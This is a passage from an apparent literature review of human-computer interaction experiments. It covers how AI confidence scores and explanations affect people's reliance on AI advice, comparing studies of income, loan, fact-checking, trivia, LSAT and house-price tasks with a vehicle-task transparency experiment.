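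There is least evidence that operators who find an error then reject the bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments that compared high with low transparency in the vehicle task. High transparency increased hits and d′ and made people more inclined to agree with the aid, but it did not reliably increase correct rejections. Some people may not have looked at the graphs, and others may have seen an error and wrongly decided that it was harmless. A cue that draws attention to the graphs could help the first group, but the second would need a display that makes the consequences of an error easier to see, perhaps by showing the recommended vehicle's lead in total weighted score.

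## What do studies of AI advice with explanations and confidence scores show?

In many human–computer interaction experiments, people judge an AI model's advice with the help of an explanation, a confidence score or both. None of the experiments below includes all four cells of the 2 × 2 design, so none can measure the interaction between the cues as Tatasciore and colleagues did. In several, every participant sees the confidence score and only the explanation varies, so these experiments test what an explanation adds once people know how confident the AI is.

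### Early experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people recruited online to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main comparison, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and chose which to keep. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants about 65%. Different groups saw a confidence score, an explanation or neither, but no group saw both.

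The confidence score showed people how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar cases, and it closely matched the AI's accuracy. People who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The score helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate.

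Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. When a person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, so at each level it must have been right in more than half of the disagreements. The average participant would therefore have done best to switch to the AI's answer every time. Knowing when the AI was less confident could help only people who could also tell which of their own predictions were unusually good.

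The explanation was a bar chart of Shapley values, which showed how far each fact pushed the AI's prediction towards a higher or lower income. The bars add up to the AI's output, so people could in principle have inferred low confidence when the bars in the two directions nearly balanced. They did not seem to do this. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people with neither cue. But each of the three groups in this comparison had only nine people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

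*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) added explanations to advice from an AI that was about as accurate as its users. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) reports that people in this study who saw the AI's prediction and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and that adding explanations to the confidence scores brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The vehicle operators also agreed more with a transparent aid, but they became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

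Papantonis and Belle gave 112 people a similar income task with one of four levels of help. The first group saw only the AI's prediction. The second also saw the AI's confidence, the third saw all of that plus how often each type of prediction was right, and the fourth saw all of that plus charts of which facts influenced the AI's predictions. No group saw an explanation without a confidence score, so the study covers only three of the four combinations of confidence and explanation.

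In the group that saw only the prediction and its confidence, people rated their reliance 9.8% higher when the AI was confident. In the two groups with more information, the AI's confidence made almost no difference to their ratings. The effect disappeared even in the group that saw the AI's record without any explanation, so explanations were not needed to remove it. In that record, predictions of a lower income were right 91% of the time and predictions of a higher income only 59%, which may have seemed a better reason for doubt than the confidence score. Explanations helped people understand the AI, both by their own ratings and on a test, but did not improve accuracy.

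### High and low confidence with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether explanations work differently when an AI is more or less confident. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information with one kind of explanation each:

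- similar past applications
- a chart of how much each fact contributed
- an if-then rule
- changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's prediction, called a counterfactual explanation

Everyone who received AI advice also saw a confidence score, so the study compares confidence scores alone with confidence scores plus explanations. This resembles the comparison between "somewhat confident" and "highly confident" missions within the labelled group of the vehicle experiment.

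People had about 3.4 times the odds of agreeing with the AI when its confidence was high, and they found those decisions easier. Cau and Spano found no significant interaction between confidence and explanation in reliance, accuracy or mental effort, although the attention account predicts that an explanation will make more difference when confidence is low.

This is weak evidence against the attention account, because the confidence scores were misleading. Among the eight loans, the AI was right on two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence, and the practice loans had the same proportions. If low scores had led people to check the explanation, they would have been checking the advice that was more often right. Cau and Spano deliberately included many errors to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the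 study a poor test of whether accurate confidence scores would help.

Participants also ranked how much each part of the screen had mattered to their decisions. They ranked the AI information (its prediction, confidence and accuracy) above the explanation when the AI's confidence was high, but the two did not differ when it was low. The study also reports that participants ranked the explanation higher overall, which is hard to reconcile with those results. One set of rankings may contain an error, so they are not good evidence about attention, including whether people turned to the explanation when they doubted the AI.

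Cau and Spano's analysis of accuracy suggests that counterfactual explanations helped mainly when the AI's advice was wrong, although they conclude that these explanations encouraged people to follow correct advice. In their model, the coefficient for counterfactual explanations is 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI is correct. If wrong advice was the baseline, as those terms imply, the explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and by only 1.03 when it was right.

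That would be an improvement in correct rejections, which transparency did not produce in the vehicle task. A person who sees that a small change would reverse a prediction may realise that the case is close. But this result came from one of many exploratory tests, and the accuracy analysis included people who worked without AI, so it does not isolate what the explanation added to the confidence score.

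### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, but an explanation of uncertainty gives reasons for its confidence level, such as a conflict between two sources. Because this links the explanation directly to the confidence level, researchers can use it to test whether people use a confidence level better when they know the reasons for it, as in the earlier example of an aid with old weather data.

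Some earlier work tested whether such explanations help people understand the score. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a test in which people choose which of several cases will receive the highest confidence score. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two studies in which counterfactual explanations of the score improved people's understanding of the AI and their trust in it. Someone could understand what lowers a score and still not know whether to follow the advice, and the 2022 paper left the effect on decisions to future work.

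In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty score. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. They had five minutes for each claim and could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

One group saw only the AI's verdict and confidence score, which the screen also restated in a sentence. A second group saw these plus reasons for the verdict, and a third saw them plus reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty. The experiment therefore compares confidence alone with confidence plus either type of explanation. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment, so the two publications count as one result.

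| | Score only | Score and reasons for verdict | Score and reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Incorrect advice used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High-certainty advice used | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low-certainty advice used | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

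Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's advice, and the effect of explanations did not depend on whether the advice was correct or how certain the AI was. Sensitivity was only 0.05 higher when people saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty than when they saw the score alone, which is little evidence that the reasons helped them decide when the uncertainty mattered. The 95% interval for this difference is roughly −0.26 to +0.36 if the decisions are treated as independent, so the experiment could have missed a gain as large as the one transparency produced in the vehicle task.

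When people saw only the certainty score, they used high-certainty advice 21 percentage points more than low-certainty advice. When they also saw reasons for the uncertainty, the gap was only 12 points. They were right to pay less attention to the score, because the AI was right on half of the claims at both certainty levels, so the score did not indicate whether the advice was correct. The difference of about 8 points between the two gaps may be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 6 points.

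An ideal user would gain nothing from such a score, with or without an explanation. Errors were no more common in low-certainty advice, so checking it more carefully than other advice would not help. The experiment therefore could not show the main benefit the attention account predicts, even if people used the score exactly as that account describes. It still tests whether the reasons help, since a conflict between documents can be informative even when the score is not.

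The wording may also have made the reasons hard to use. The AI rated one claim, that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it, "False" with 31% certainty. Its explanation listed matching and conflicting phrases, including a match between "expended to" and "invested in building" that lowered its certainty. This describes what affected the calculation but gives a reader little idea whether the verdict is wrong. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing, while others used them to judge when to trust the AI less.

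Explanations most clearly affected how much people checked the documents. In the group with only the score, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with slightly more than half in the other groups. The explanations seem to have partly replaced the documents, rather than the confidence score, without making people noticeably worse at judging the advice. Comparing how often people opened the documents at high and low certainty would test more directly whether the score guides attention.

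### Expert teams with advice from two AI systems

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The study can show which information people mentioned and which features were associated with good decisions. But because the confidence scores and explanations always appeared together, it can't show what would have happened without one or both of them.

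The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI chosen at random. A researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Players could have read a score without mentioning it, so these figures cover only the influences they discussed.

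The confidence scores deserved little weight in this setting, because when people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was barely better than chance. Different developers built the 16 systems, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a score of 90% from one system did not necessarily mean the same as it did from another.

One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first AI used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it. The confidence scores favoured the wrong answer, but anyone who knows that boron and fluorine have atomic numbers 5 and 9 can find the midpoint, 7, and see which explanation is right.

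Teams made better decisions about switching answers when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, and they abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such explanations. On one question, one AI agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct.

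The way an explanation looked could also mislead players. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted whether an AI was right. The best predictors of which answer people chose included quotations and similarity to the question's wording. Only grounding in evidence was a leading predictor of both the AI's correctness and people's choices. A quotation in an explanation may therefore work partly like a high confidence score, by making an answer seem dependable.

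Agreement between the two AIs also acted like a confidence score. Teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same correct one, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. If one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. People may estimate an AI's reliability from whatever the display offers and ignore the official confidence score.

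Gor and colleagues did not vary the scores or explanations at random. An AI may produce both a better explanation and a higher score when a question is easy, so the explanation itself may not have caused the 12% difference. Still, the difference suggests that simply comparing "explanation" with "no explanation" can hide large differences in quality.

### Different cues for different tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the cues in visual puzzles and in logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Different groups saw the AI's answer alone, with an explanation, or with the probability it gave to each option. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, nobody saw an explanation and probabilities together. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of ten questions.

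On the visual puzzles, the AI's answer helped a great deal, but adding an explanation or probabilities did not reliably help further. People shown probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of any group. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people shown a written explanation, though the differences in error correction between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the type of cue may not fully account for the difference.

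The results on the LSAT questions were quite different:

| | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanation helped people accept good answers and correct bad ones, so it did more than encourage agreement. This may be partly because readers can check a written argument against the text of the question, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern may be harder to follow. Ease of checking cannot fully explain the result, however, because experts' explanations of the same kind of question helped much less.

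Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues without a confidence score and found a 7-point gain in accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues added explanations to a confidence score, accuracy did not improve. We would expect this pattern if the two cues were redundant, but the comparison is weak. With 20 people in each group, the 7-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the two studies used different participants and AI models.

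People also made poor use of the probabilities. After the visual puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the data. It accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, though the rule might do less well with new puzzles because it was tested on the same data. The probabilities seem to have contained useful information that people missed, and their small effect doesn't show that they were redundant with anything else on the screen.

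In a separate experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after they saw an explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after they saw the explanation. An explanation can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate, which would weaken any warning from a low AI confidence score.

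### Explaining what the user does not already know

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo and colleagues tested explanations that show what an AI's prediction adds to human judgement. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Nobody saw a confidence score, so the experiment covers only predictions shown with an explanation alone or with neither cue.

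The houses had six features. The researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on unfamiliar scales, so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate alone, but the first could still improve a person's own estimate more because it used the disguised features.

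One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it. A third group saw those amounts with highlights on the features through which the AI added information people lacked. To choose the highlights, Guo and colleagues first collected estimates from other people, then calculated how much an ideal decision-maker with those estimates would gain from the AI's prediction. They divided that gain among the features, much as Shapley values divide a prediction.

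With the AI that used all six features, the ordinary explanation, which showed everything that had influenced the AI, made almost no difference. People reduced their average error by 5.9 percentage points with it and 6.0 points without it. The highlights, which showed where the AI could add something new, increased the reduction to 6.9 points and so were apparently more useful.

With the AI that had less to add, highlights may have made people less accurate than they would otherwise have been. People with highlights reduced their error by 5.3 points, compared with an average of 6.0 across all three groups with this AI. If the groups were about equal in size, the other two averaged about 6.3. The highlights may have led people to give this AI's predictions the wrong weight.

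Like a confidence score, these highlights partly indicate how much to rely on the AI. But a score estimates whether the AI is right, while the highlights show what it adds to the person's own judgement. An AI can be very confident about something the user already knows, or only fairly confident about something the user could not have known. Showing both the score and the highlights might help a user more than showing either alone, but this experiment did not test the two together. It also guaranteed a gap in people's knowledge by disguising features, and real gaps may be harder to identify.

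### How these tasks compare with an operator's

The tasks differ from the vehicle task in ways that affect whether the two cues could work together.

| Study | Could users check the explanation? | Was more confident advice more accurate? | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Yes, against the map | Yes, 90% correct compared with 60% | Trained students |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only roughly | Yes | Online workers with some practice |
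| Cau and Spano | Only roughly | No, 50% correct compared with 75% | Mostly people new to loan decisions |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes, against two documents | No, 50% correct at both levels | Online workers |
| Gor and colleagues | Often, using their own knowledge | Barely, when people and AI disagreed | Experienced players |

Many AI explanations are hard to check because they show only what influenced the model, and not what should have. A chart might show that an applicant's income counted strongly in favour of a loan, but the user has no separate record of how strongly it should count, as the map provided in the vehicle task. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people verify the advice. If so, a low confidence score that makes someone study a loan chart for longer may achieve little.

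The fact-checking task allows better checking, but most participants already opened both documents for every claim, so a low confidence score could do little to make them check more.

Researchers often balance correct and incorrect advice across confidence levels to separate the effects of correctness and confidence. As a result, the confidence score can't help people identify errors. Such experiments usually show that people respond to the score, but they can't show whether an explanation makes it more useful. Testing that requires an informative score, like the labels in the vehicle task.

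The scores in the loan and fact-checking studies were also not automation confidence in the strict sense. Both studies calculated certainty from the spread of the model's predictions, and both showed participants scores below 50% for a choice between two answers. If "false" has a 31% probability of being correct, then "true" is more likely. Participants might reasonably have taken the number as a rough grade, or they might have thought that it contradicted the AI's answer.

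Users' prior knowledge may matter most for explanations of uncertainty. The trivia players could recognise a faulty clue, but people judging unfamiliar loans had little outside knowledge to check an explanation against. Participants in the fact-checking study often wanted to know who had written the documents, but Warren and colleagues had deliberately hidden this information. If users were told that the AI was uncertain because two named sources disagreed, a professional fact-checker might know at once which one to believe, while a novice might learn only that the sources conflict.
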